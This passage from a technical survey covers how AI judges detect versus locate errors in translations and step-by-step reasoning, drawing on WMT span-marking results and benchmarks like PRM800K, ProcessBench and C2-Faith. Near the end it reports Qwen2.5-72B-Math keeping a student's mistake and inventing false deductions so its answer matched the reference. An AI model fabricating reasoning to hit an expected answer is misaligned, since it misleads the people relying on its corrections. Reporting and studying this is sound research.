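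A judge that detects errors well should also locate them fairly well if its mistakes are independent and it can judge a prefix without seeing what follows, but either assumption could be wrong.

#### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question helps only if the judge's mistakes vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave a response the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, although their scores correlated only weakly with people's on several kinds of task. A majority vote among such scores nearly always matches the first score. Other judges are less consistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that an unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts. Voting should remove some of that noise, but it won't remove a bias that every rerun shares, such as the preference for whichever answer comes first that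 *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, likewise concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

Voting among different models helps only a little when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their mistakes had been independent. The three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If their answers about prefixes followed the same pattern, voting would raise localization accuracy in a 16-step solution from about 72% to 76%, instead of to 93%. A larger panel can have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective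 Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with almost none if their mistakes had been independent.

A judge may also make the same mistake about every prefix. If it never detects the error in step 11, it will label every prefix clean, and the search will end by wrongly selecting step 16.

#### Prefixes that look sound

The 66% figure also depends on the assumption that all the questions are equally hard. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) points out that comparisons close to the target are much harder in many applications. That seems likely for reasoning too, because a prefix that ends at the wrong step contains the error but none of its consequences.

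Suppose step 3 of a solution takes a tank's capacity from a data sheet that the judge can't see, and gives it as 240 litres when the true figure is 420. Steps 4 to 8 use the number correctly, and step 9 arrives at a negative volume of water. The judge will reasonably find no error in the first eight steps and an error in the first nine, so a correct binary search will locate the error at step 9 instead of step 3.

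In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. They prove that checking each step only against the steps before it cannot always find the earliest point at which an inconsistency shows. When Llama 3.3 70B checked steps in order on an addition task with reasoning of varying length, it scored 99.4% on the shortest problems and 46.6% on the longest. Their method, which also checks whether each step supports the next, fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

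Instructions to a judge can blur this distinction. In a prompt from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model must find the step where the reasoning first went wrong, even if the failure becomes visible only later. But the prompt defines a wrong step as one that the model can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps. In the tank example, that definition identifies the right step only if the model counts the unsupported 240 litres as an error before anything has visibly gone wrong.

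### Verdicts from shortcuts

A judge can also reach a verdict without examining the part that is wrong. Suppose it solves each problem itself, gets 90% of them right, and flags any solution whose final answer differs from its own. Suppose also that every flawed solution in the test set ends in a wrong answer. The judge will wrongly flag 10% of the correct solutions and catch nearly all the flawed ones, missing only those whose wrong answer matches its own. But comparing final answers doesn't show where an error is, so the judge could only guess which step of a 12-step solution is wrong.

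This shortcut fails when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. The judge would pass about 90% of such solutions, so researchers can check for the shortcut by scoring these solutions separately.

Prompt writers sometimes try to stop a model from judging a solution only by its final answer. One verifier prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the model to inspect the solution step by step and not to write a full solution itself. But the same prompt refers the model to the expected answer and asks for a true-or-false verdict, so the model could still compare only the two answers. A model can also reach the right verdict about a software security vulnerability through bad reasoning, and accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts won't reveal this. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to audit that reasoning.

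Judges can also use style as a shortcut. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested how often Qwen-2.5-coder preferred the same piece of code when asked again. Its preferences were unstable, but a cue based on sentiment made them much more consistent, at roughly 86% for code generation and repair. The researchers suspect that the model was responding to the cue and had stopped evaluating the code, in which case its preference couldn't help locate a faulty line.

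Radiologists may also judge a mammogram abnormal without knowing where the abnormality is. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes experiments by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists saw a mammogram for half a second. They could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, but could not mark the abnormality more often than chance. They also did better than chance with images of a breast with no visible abnormality when the woman had signs of cancer in the other breast. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* mentions the hypothesis that such judgements draw on the overall texture of the tissue.

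Carrigan and colleagues doubted that the radiologists had no idea where to look. They showed 160 mammograms to 12 experienced readers, some for only a quarter of a second. When readers correctly reported a mass in dense tissue after that brief look, they clicked on it 10.8% of the time, against 4.4% by chance. Counting near misses raised this to 20.4%, against 9.1% by chance. In dense tissue, detections without a location were no more common than lucky guesses would produce. Near misses and lucky guesses could also explain some of the apparent gap between an AI judge's ability to detect errors and its ability to locate them. In *C2-Faith*, the judges that missed the exact step often came close to it.

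In other tasks, judges have fewer shortcuts. To tell that an answer contradicts a source, a judge normally has to find the relevant passage first. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), when judges flagged an error, they cited the right passage as evidence 94.0% to 98.5% of the time.

### The right place but the wrong verdict

A judge can also find the suspicious passage but not know enough to decide whether it is wrong. Suppose 100 notes about patients with rheumatoid arthritis give the dose of methotrexate as 15 mg a day, and 100 otherwise identical notes give it as 15 mg a week. Patients take the drug weekly, and a daily dose could kill them. A judge that associates methotrexate with dosing errors, but doesn't know the correct schedule, might pick out the dosage sentence in every note and flag all 200. It would locate every error, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. *Toward Better Assessment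 of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in real clinical notes, where models often cited the right sentence but called both the flawed note and its clean counterpart erroneous.

To locate an error, a judge has to compare the parts of a document with each other, but to detect one it also has to compare the document with an outside standard. If clumsy style raises every segment's suspicion score by the same amount, the most suspicious segment stays the same, but the judge's verdict on whether the document contains an error may change.

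Even a small effect of this kind can reverse the gap in the translation example. Suppose 10% of the variance in each segment's score comes from something that affects all of a translation's segments equally. This shared variation doesn't cancel when the judge adds up the scores, so the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to 33, and the AUC for whole translations falls from 0.92 to about 0.67. The AUC for telling flawed segments from sound ones within a translation is then about 0.72, so the judge is slightly better at ranking segments than at ranking whole translations.

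### Errors without a single place

If a company reports revenue of $10 million, costs of $7 million and a profit of $4 million, at least one number is wrong. A judge can detect the error by subtraction, but it needs the company's accounts to tell which number is wrong. Without them, a guess would be right a third of the time if each number were equally likely to be the mistake. When one step of a solution doesn't fit the next, Wang and colleagues have a model repair each candidate step and check whether the inconsistency disappears. That method wouldn't locate the company's error, because changing any one of the three numbers would restore consistency.

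When an AI agent fails at a task, several steps may count as the location of the error. *FALAT* (2026) sorts steps into root causes, steps that pass an error on, symptoms, and contributing steps that were not enough to cause the failure alone. For example, an agent might read the wrong column of a spreadsheet, average it and report an impossible figure. The first step is the root cause, the second passes the error on, and the third is a symptom.

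Omissions leave nothing in the text to mark, and they may also be harder to detect. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, removed important steps from some explanations of moral judgements about images and put contradictions into others. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether each explanation contained an error and of what type. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. People also noticed fewer omissions (39%) than contradictions (69%).

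Asking again did not help much. In a test with 50 omissions and five attempts at each, 28.4% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 81% of the omissions would have been found at least once, but only 42% were.

The wording of the prompt made more difference. A generic prompt caught 31% of omissions, and a prompt that listed the possible types of error caught 79%, both with a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90%, but its false alarm rate was 50%. Almost any explanation leaves something out, so a judge that looks for gaps also has to decide which ones matter.

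## Error spans in machine translation

Researchers have tested judges of machine translation on both assessing translations and locating errors. WMT was already scoring error spans in 2019, and its 2025 competition had separate tasks for scoring translations, marking their errors and correcting them. Lavie and colleagues, who organized it, illustrate the tasks with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A system might give this translation 25 out of 100, mark the mistranslated words, or rewrite it as "We don't speak Italian."

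### From marked spans to a score

Human annotators at WMT follow one of two protocols. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and rates it minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Almaghout and colleagues use the standard weights:

MQM score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors).

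If an annotator marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a punctuation error, the translation scores −10.1. A translation with no marked errors scores 0.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categorizing them by type, and then sets an overall score on a slider from 0 to 100. The guidance labels 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". An MQM score is always calculated from the marked errors, but an ESA annotator can mark one short error and give the translation 30 because the whole passage reads badly.

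For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) published a rule for turning a judge's spans into an ESA-style score. The score starts at 100 and drops by 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, stopping at 0. The exception is a single major error that covers the whole segment, which scores 0. The Italian example would score 77.5, even though the translation gets the speaker and the language wrong, because the penalties don't depend on the length of the text. This problem should be less serious at WMT than in a four-word example, since segments there are now usually several sentences long.

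### Three ways to mark a span

xCOMET, by Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), is a trained tagger. It reads the translation together with the source text, a reference translation, or both, and splits the translation into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to an error and how severe the error is. Neighbouring tokens labelled as errors form a span. The same network also produces a quality score. Its labels are attached to tokens in the translation, so the position of each span is never in doubt.

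Other judges are general language models that list the errors in a translation. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) prompted GPT-4 to do this without any extra training, and called the method GEMBA-MQM. Fernandes and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, AutoMQM, and found that fine-tuning a model to list errors can work better than prompting alone. Perrella and colleagues prompted their own judges with an explanation of the error categories and severity levels, followed by instructions to find possible errors, analyse and verify each one, and return the final list in a fixed format.

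Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B to generate error spans, using MQM annotations from earlier WMT competitions. Each training example appeared once with a reference translation and once without, so that the model could work with or without one. For each error, the resulting model, GemSpanEval, quotes the wrong words and gives a severity and a category.

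A program then has to find the quoted words in the translation, which is easy only if they appear once. If the translation is "She put the key on the table and left the house" and the judge quotes "the", a simple search will always choose the first of the three matches. In the English–German data from WMT24, 21% of marked spans had this problem. Juraska and colleagues therefore trained GemSpanEval to add the words on either side until the quotation was unique, as in "left the house". In Chinese and Japanese, it adds one character at a time.

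The extra context raised F1 on the English–German data by only 0.08 points. The scoring rule counted characters, and ambiguous spans tend to be short. They made up 22% of the spans in the team's competition entry but only 5% of the marked characters. A rule that weighted every span equally would probably show a larger benefit. AIP, another WMT25 entry, avoided the search by having a model insert numbered tags into the translation around the errors.

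Some errors don't have a single position. FACET, a judge built on GPT-4.1-mini and described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), also looks for inconsistencies, such as a name translated in two different ways. An inconsistency between separate passages can lower the score and prevent an error-free verdict without appearing among the marked spans.

Fine-tuning did not always help. On Japanese–Chinese translations from WMT24, it lowered Gemma 3's score from 28.4 to 25.3. Juraska and colleagues suggest that the results depend heavily on the annotators' habits, which vary between years and languages. Even a version trained on the test annotations themselves reached only 37.1.

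### The WMT25 results

The scoring task measured judges at two levels. At the system level, a judge does well if it agrees with people about which translation systems are better and how clear the differences are. At the segment level, it has to rank translations of the same passage in the order that people would.

GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level score, 0.849, on the 14 language pairs with reference translations. At the segment level, it scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a much older program that compares short strings of characters with the reference. Claude 4 scored 0.833 at the system level and 0.352 at the segment level. Neither model had access to the reference, which gave chrF an advantage, but Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why such simple programs did so well.

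In the span-marking task, GemSpanEval had the highest average F1, at 13.5, ahead of xCOMET-XXL at 12.6 and AIP at 11.6. The organizers compared these entries with a second set of human annotations. They report a human average of 47.5, but the 14 scores they list actually average 40.0. GemSpanEval's average on the same 14 language pairs is 13.0. The human lead varied a great deal:

| English into | Best automatic F1 | Second human F1 |
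|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4 | 93.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Ukrainian | 9.0 | 36.9 |
| Chinese | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Japanese | 10.1 | 12.0 |

Part of this lead comes from noticing that an entire translation is unacceptable. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators gave these translations 0 and marked the whole text, so their spans matched almost perfectly. The four models in that study gave these translations high scores, despite instructions to give 0 to any translation in the wrong variety of a language. Some systems also produced the wrong script for Serbian and a mixture of languages for Bhojpuri, and annotators often marked whole segments in Maasai. Without these four languages, the human average falls to 27.1 and GemSpanEval's to 10.1. The gap is still large, though the human figure may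 be too high because the same person may have annotated some translations twice.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether judges could pick out translations that people had scored below 10. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator got an F1 of 98% and Claude 4 got 77%, but a baseline that doesn't use the translation got 76%. When 60% of translations are bad, flagging every translation gives an F1 of 75%, so Claude 4 did hardly any better than that. If the systems in the span-marking task had the same trouble, their low scores on such texts come partly from failing to detect errors.

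For the correction task, the organizers supplied 6,000 translations with automatic scores and error marks. They used an automatic judge, COMETKiwi, to score how much each entry's corrections changed the translations' quality. Four of the six entries made the translations worse on average. The best entry used the supplied score to choose a model to retranslate the text, which raised the COMETKiwi score by 0.020. The worst replaced the marked words with blanks for a model to fill in, which lowered the score by 0.011.

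Poor error marks could explain that loss, but so could the repair method, since filling in blanks is an awkward way to fix word order or restore a missing sentence. The measurement is also doubtful, because COMETKiwi's system-level result in the scoring task was 0.526, barely above the 0.509 of a baseline that doesn't use the translation.

#### Scoring the same spans again

Perrella and colleagues re-scored the entries for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, the two language pairs with MQM annotations, using the partial-credit rule they recommend. They also added four general models. One of these, Qwen3 235b, did best, with an F1 of 22.4. GemSpanEval without a reference scored 20.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19.9 and xCOMET-XXL 18.3. A general model with a detailed prompt could therefore do about as well as a model trained specifically to mark translation errors.

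Judges reached similar scores with different balances of precision and recall. Qwen3 had a precision of 17% and a recall of 31%, while AIP's second entry had a precision of 37% and a recall of 12%. AIP prompted its model to mark only errors it was confident about, which seems to have worked.

The official WMT25 results suggest the opposite, with AIP's recall higher than its precision, but the two columns may be swapped. For Egyptian Arabic, they list a precision of 2.5% and a recall of 30.4%, which would mean that AIP marked about twelve times as much text as the annotators. That seems implausible because the annotators often marked entire segments. Swapping the columns back would resolve this and leave F1 unchanged.

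The competition entries had an average precision of 22% against MQM annotations but only 10% against ESA annotations. The languages were different, but ESA annotators also tend to mark fewer errors, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators did not mark.

### Comparing models with people

For a fairer comparison with humans, Perrella and colleagues used the older test sets with three annotators per translation. They scored two of the sets of annotations and the output of four models against the third set of annotations. The figures are F1 scores with partial credit.

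| Test set | First human | Second human | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 31.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 29.9 (Qwen3 235b) |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 32.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 40.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Human annotators clearly outperformed the models in English–German. In the other two language pairs, the best model beat one of the two human annotators and came close to the other.

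*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used the same test sets and annotations but got a different result from comparing only the total quality scores. Automatic systems consistently matched or surpassed the human annotators. Proietti and colleagues suspected problems with the measures, the annotations and the difficulty of the test sets, and did not take the result as proof that machines judge translations as well as people.

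Perrella and colleagues think misplaced errors may explain part of the difference. Suppose a translation has one major error, in its second sentence. A judge misses it and marks a harmless phrase in the fourth sentence as a major error. The annotator and the judge both score the translation −5, so the judge's score looks perfect, but its F1 for spans is zero. The judge would also reach −5 if it instead marked five harmless phrases as minor errors.

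Mistakes can also cancel across segments, which may be why GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems so well. Suppose one translation system is better than another by 1 point on every segment, and the judge's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge will score the better system higher on only 54% of segments. If its estimates are averaged over 400 segments, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.5, and the judge will pick the better system 98% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake the judge makes on every segment, such as accepting the wrong variety of Arabic.

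Cancellation also helps human annotators, so it doesn't fully explain why automatic systems caught up with them on scores. Automatic systems may also benefit from being able to predict roughly the average score that annotators would give, while each person's score reflects how strict that person is. Hedging in this way is harder when marking a span. The two papers also tested different judges, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after Proietti and colleagues published their results. Together, the results suggest a gap between scoring and locating errors, but neither paper measures that gap for a single judge.

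In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues compared models with people more closely, on an unpublished test set covering 70 language pairs. Most of their models agreed with people about the number of major errors in a segment at least as well as people agreed with one another. But in most error categories, people agreed with one another about error spans better than the models agreed with them.

A newer model has marked spans more accurately, although in a small test. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* used 225 translated benchmark questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.13 for LLaMA-4. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Each language had only one annotator, so the study can't show whether a second person would have done better than GPT-5.2. The matching rule also made it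 easier for long spans to match, because two spans had to share only 80% of the shorter one.

### Recognizing error-free translations

Almaghout and colleagues also measured how well annotators and models agreed on which segments had no errors. They used MQM annotations from WMT23 and ESA annotations from WMT25. The table gives the F1 between pairs of human annotators and between each model and the human annotators. Spans count as matching if they overlap at all.

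| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, spans | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| WMT23, error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| WMT25, spans | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| WMT25, error-free segments | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

On the WMT23 data, Qwen3.5 agreed with people about which segments were error-free significantly better than people agreed with one another, though it was worse than people at marking spans. Its agreement on error-free segments was still very low, at 0.15. The segments were long, and one annotator often marked a small imperfection that another left unmarked. On the WMT25 data, people did much better than every model on both measures.

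DeepSeek-V3.1 shows a clearer gap between locating errors and detecting them. On the WMT25 data, it matched human spans as well as the other models did, but its F1 for error-free segments was only 0.05. It may have marked something in almost every segment. A few extra marks lower span F1 only modestly, but a single mark in an error-free segment causes the whole segment to be misclassified.

The models had particular trouble with small errors. On the WMT23 data, the spans people marked as punctuation errors matched with an F1 of 0.28, while no model scored above 0.06. For mistranslations, GPT-OSS-120B equalled the human figure of 0.37. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 ran with reasoning turned off, and GPT-OSS-120B ran on its low reasoning setting, so these results may understate the three models' abilities.

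#### The 2026 competition

WMT (2026) added a task in which judges only say whether a segment is free of errors. A company could publish the segments that pass without human review. By default, WMT also enters each span-marking system in this task and in the scoring task, using the system's marks to produce a verdict and a score. This lets researchers compare detection and localization on the same output. The task descriptions predate the scoring, so they contain no results.

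The span-marking task uses the rule from Perrella and colleagues, with a weight of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. The planned baselines include xCOMET, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 spans marked by human annotators in the translations of 48 systems, and 49% of those spans are major errors.

For the new task, a segment counts as error-free only if annotators marked nothing in it and gave it a score of at least 85. If they marked nothing but scored it 80, a judge must call it flawed to be correct, even though the answer key gives no location for the flaw.

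WMT scores these verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less misleading than accuracy when one kind of segment is much more common than the other. If TP and TN are the numbers of error-free and flawed segments that the judge labels correctly, FP is the number of flawed segments it calls error-free, and FN is the number of error-free segments it calls flawed, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

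A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A judge that calls every segment flawed also scores 0 by convention, no matter how common errors are. The hypothetical judge that flagged 90 of 100 flawed solutions and 40 of 100 clean ones would score 0.52.

The automatic conversion may underestimate how well some systems can detect errors, because a single mark makes the verdict "flawed". If a system makes false marks at random, averaging one for every two error-free segments, it will leave about 61% of those segments unmarked. At an average of two false marks per segment, it will leave only about 14% unmarked. The same system might give much better verdicts if it could ignore its least confident marks, so evaluators should compare its converted verdicts with ones it gives directly.

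## The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Unlike a translation, which can contain many unrelated errors, a flawed chain of reasoning has one step where it first goes wrong. Researchers give the judge a problem and a numbered solution and ask it to name that step or say that there is none.

In a chain of reasoning, detecting an error and locating it ought to be almost the same skill. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that without a final answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A judge that read the steps in order and stopped at the first one it judged wrong would reach a verdict and identify a location at the same time. It could still flag a flawed solution at the wrong step, either by rejecting a sound step before the error or by accepting the error and rejecting a later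 step.

### How researchers built the test sets

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. People labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, using "neutral" for doubtful cases such as a valid but misleading step. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them toward one method. In about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

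For PRM800K, OpenAI mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that its own reward model (a model trained to score solutions) had rated highly, so many of the errors were ones a model had already failed to detect. Labellers qualified by matching the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so the dataset probably contains a fair number of wrong labels. OpenAI built PRM800K to train models with step-level rewards, but other researchers have since made tests from it by inserting errors into its correct solutions. PRMBench is one of these tests, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves judges trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench results.

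Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, wanted errors that nobody could dispute. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. In one chain, PaLM 2 has to put four words in alphabetical order. Step 4 wrongly leaves out "hypochlorite" and lists only "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa", but the final answer includes the missing word and is correct. At least three people labelled each chain in four of the tasks, and they agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 or more). A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task.

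ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to harder problems, written by 12 open models. Its experts often disagreed about where the errors were. Zheng and colleagues gave the experts reference solutions, because even people with doctoral-level training hesitated when unsure of the right approach. The team started with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to the hardest problems. A judge that checked only final answers would therefore pass 259 of the 759 flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

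*LSR-Ben* later extended the task to scientific and logical reasoning, and DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), extended it to the much longer chains that reasoning models write.

### Finding and correcting mistakes in 2023

Tyen and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2. When the models saw a whole chain and had to name the first mistake, GPT-4 did best, with 39.8% of its answers correct. The others scored between 10% and 30%. Asking GPT-4 for a yes or no on each step in turn raised its score to 52.9%.

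Across models, the extra questions considerably lowered accuracy on chains without errors, probably because each one was another chance to raise a false alarm. This drop is hard to see in the overall score because most of the chains contained errors. Having the model write out its reasoning about every step gave erratic results. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on shuffled objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

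The researchers also checked whether a reported mistake predicted a wrong final answer. On word sorting, GPT-4 located mistakes poorly, giving the right location for 35% of whole chains, while its verdicts had a weighted average F1 of 81.5%. The difference between these scores overstates the gap between detection and localization, because 85% of the chains had wrong answers and a judge that called every chain wrong would have scored 78%, almost as high as GPT-4.

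To test correction separately, the researchers used the true location of each mistake. They cut off PaLM 2's chain just before the first wrong step and had the model write that step again, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. PaLM 2 then continued from the new step to a new answer. This fixed 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers chose the location at random. It also made up to 11% of right answers wrong, compared with 7% to 16% for random locations.

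The claim that models "can correct" errors seems generous, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 also only had to write something different, not understand its mistake. And the random choice was sometimes "no mistake", which left the chain unchanged, so the comparison shows the combined value of knowing whether there is a mistake and where it is. Still, knowing the location clearly helped. In simulations with less reliable locations, correction fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. None of the five models was that accurate overall.

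### One altered step in 450 chains

*C2-Faith* measures detection and localization on the same chains, with errors in known positions. It starts from 450 PRM800K solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which every step has a positive label. A language model rewrote one step in each solution, between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that the step sounded plausible but no longer followed from what came before. The other steps stayed the same. One edit replaced "5! = 120" with "4! = 24", and another turned an addition into a subtraction.

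Three judges read the altered chains and, separately, the originals.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Within two steps, if flagged | 76.4% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Original chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges flagged altered chains more often than they named the altered step, by 32 points for GPT-4.1, 33 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 26 for o4-mini. Near misses account for some of this gap. When the judges flagged an altered chain, they named the exact step 63% to 72% of the time and came within two steps 76% to 81% of the time.

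The judges did much better when they didn't have to search for the error. In another experiment, they saw the chain only up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. o4-mini correctly rejected 92% of the altered steps, though it had located only 68% of them in the full chains. It wrongly rejected 10% of the original steps, compared with 40% of the original chains, but a whole chain contains many more sound steps that a judge could wrongly flag.

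#### How far false alarms inflate the gap

A judge that flags half of all correct chains will flag about half of the altered ones even if it never detects the altered step. A rough correction is possible if false alarms are as common in altered chains as in correct ones and unrelated to whether the judge detects the real error. GPT-4.1 passed 45.1% of the original chains and 10.7% of the altered ones. On those assumptions, it missed the altered step in about 24% of the altered chains (0.107 / 0.451) and detected it in the other 76%. Measured from 76% instead of the 89% it flagged, its gap is 19 points.

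The rest of the gap could have the same cause. Suppose the judge reports the first step that looks suspicious. It will then name a sound step whenever a false alarm comes before the altered step. The altered steps are, on average, about 60% of the way through, so if false alarms are spread evenly along the chain, about 60% of them will come first. GPT-4.1 should then name the exact step in

0.763 × (1 − 0.549 × 0.6) = 51%

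of the altered chains. The same calculation for all three judges gives:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 32 points | 33 points | 26 points |
| Gap after the correction | 19 points | 21 points | 22 points |
| Predicted exact localization | 51% | 54% | 68% |
| Actual exact localization | 58% | 56% | 68% |

So false alarms alone could produce a gap about as large as the one in *C2-Faith*, even if judges had no separate weakness at locating errors. But this estimate rests on crude assumptions. A confusing chain probably makes a judge more likely both to raise a false alarm and to miss the real error. Some of the "false" alarms may be real faults that PRM800K's labellers overlooked, although that is unlikely to explain alarms on 40% to 55% of the original chains.

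False alarms would also help explain why the judges tended to point too early. On average, GPT-4.1 pointed 0.8 steps before the altered step, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.4 steps before and o4-mini 1.2 steps before. *C2-Faith* similarly suggests that judges settle on the first suspicious step instead of reading on. But false alarms can't fully explain the early pointing, because o4-mini raised the fewest in full chains and still pointed earliest on average.

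### Judges with a reference solution

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models locate errors in math solutions better when given a reference solution, which spares them from solving the problem first. They used 1,002 wrong student attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K. Every solution contained an error, so the test measured only whether models could locate it.

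The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located with no reference, with the reference solution, and with a corrected version of the student's own solution.

| | Students: none | Reference | Corrected | PRM800K: none | Reference | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
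| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random step | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

Even with the reference solution, GPT-4o gave the wrong location for 36% of the students' errors and 56% of those in PRM800K. One difficulty is that the reference may solve the problem differently. In one example, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and never uses x. A judge can tell that the answers differ, but it can't find the mistake by comparing the solutions line by line.

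The researchers therefore had each model rewrite the student's solution first, keeping the student's method and changing only what was wrong. The model then compared the original with this corrected version. That helped most models, especially on PRM800K. LearnLM gained little, perhaps because Google had already tuned it for finding mistakes and giving feedback.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with the corrected version than with no reference. It often left the student's first mistake in place and added false deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference, even though it could solve these problems correctly by itself. Across the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in a student's attempt. However, most models solved nearly all the grade-school problems, so there was little variation in solving ability from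 which to detect a correlation.

In this study, whether the models pointed too early or too late depended on the type of error. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to name a step well after the real error. They pointed slightly too early when a variable was missing or superfluous, and showed no clear tendency for calculation errors. A misreading may look harmless until a later step exposes it, which fits Wang and colleagues' distinction between the step that introduces an error and the step that reveals it.

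### Stronger judges and harder problems

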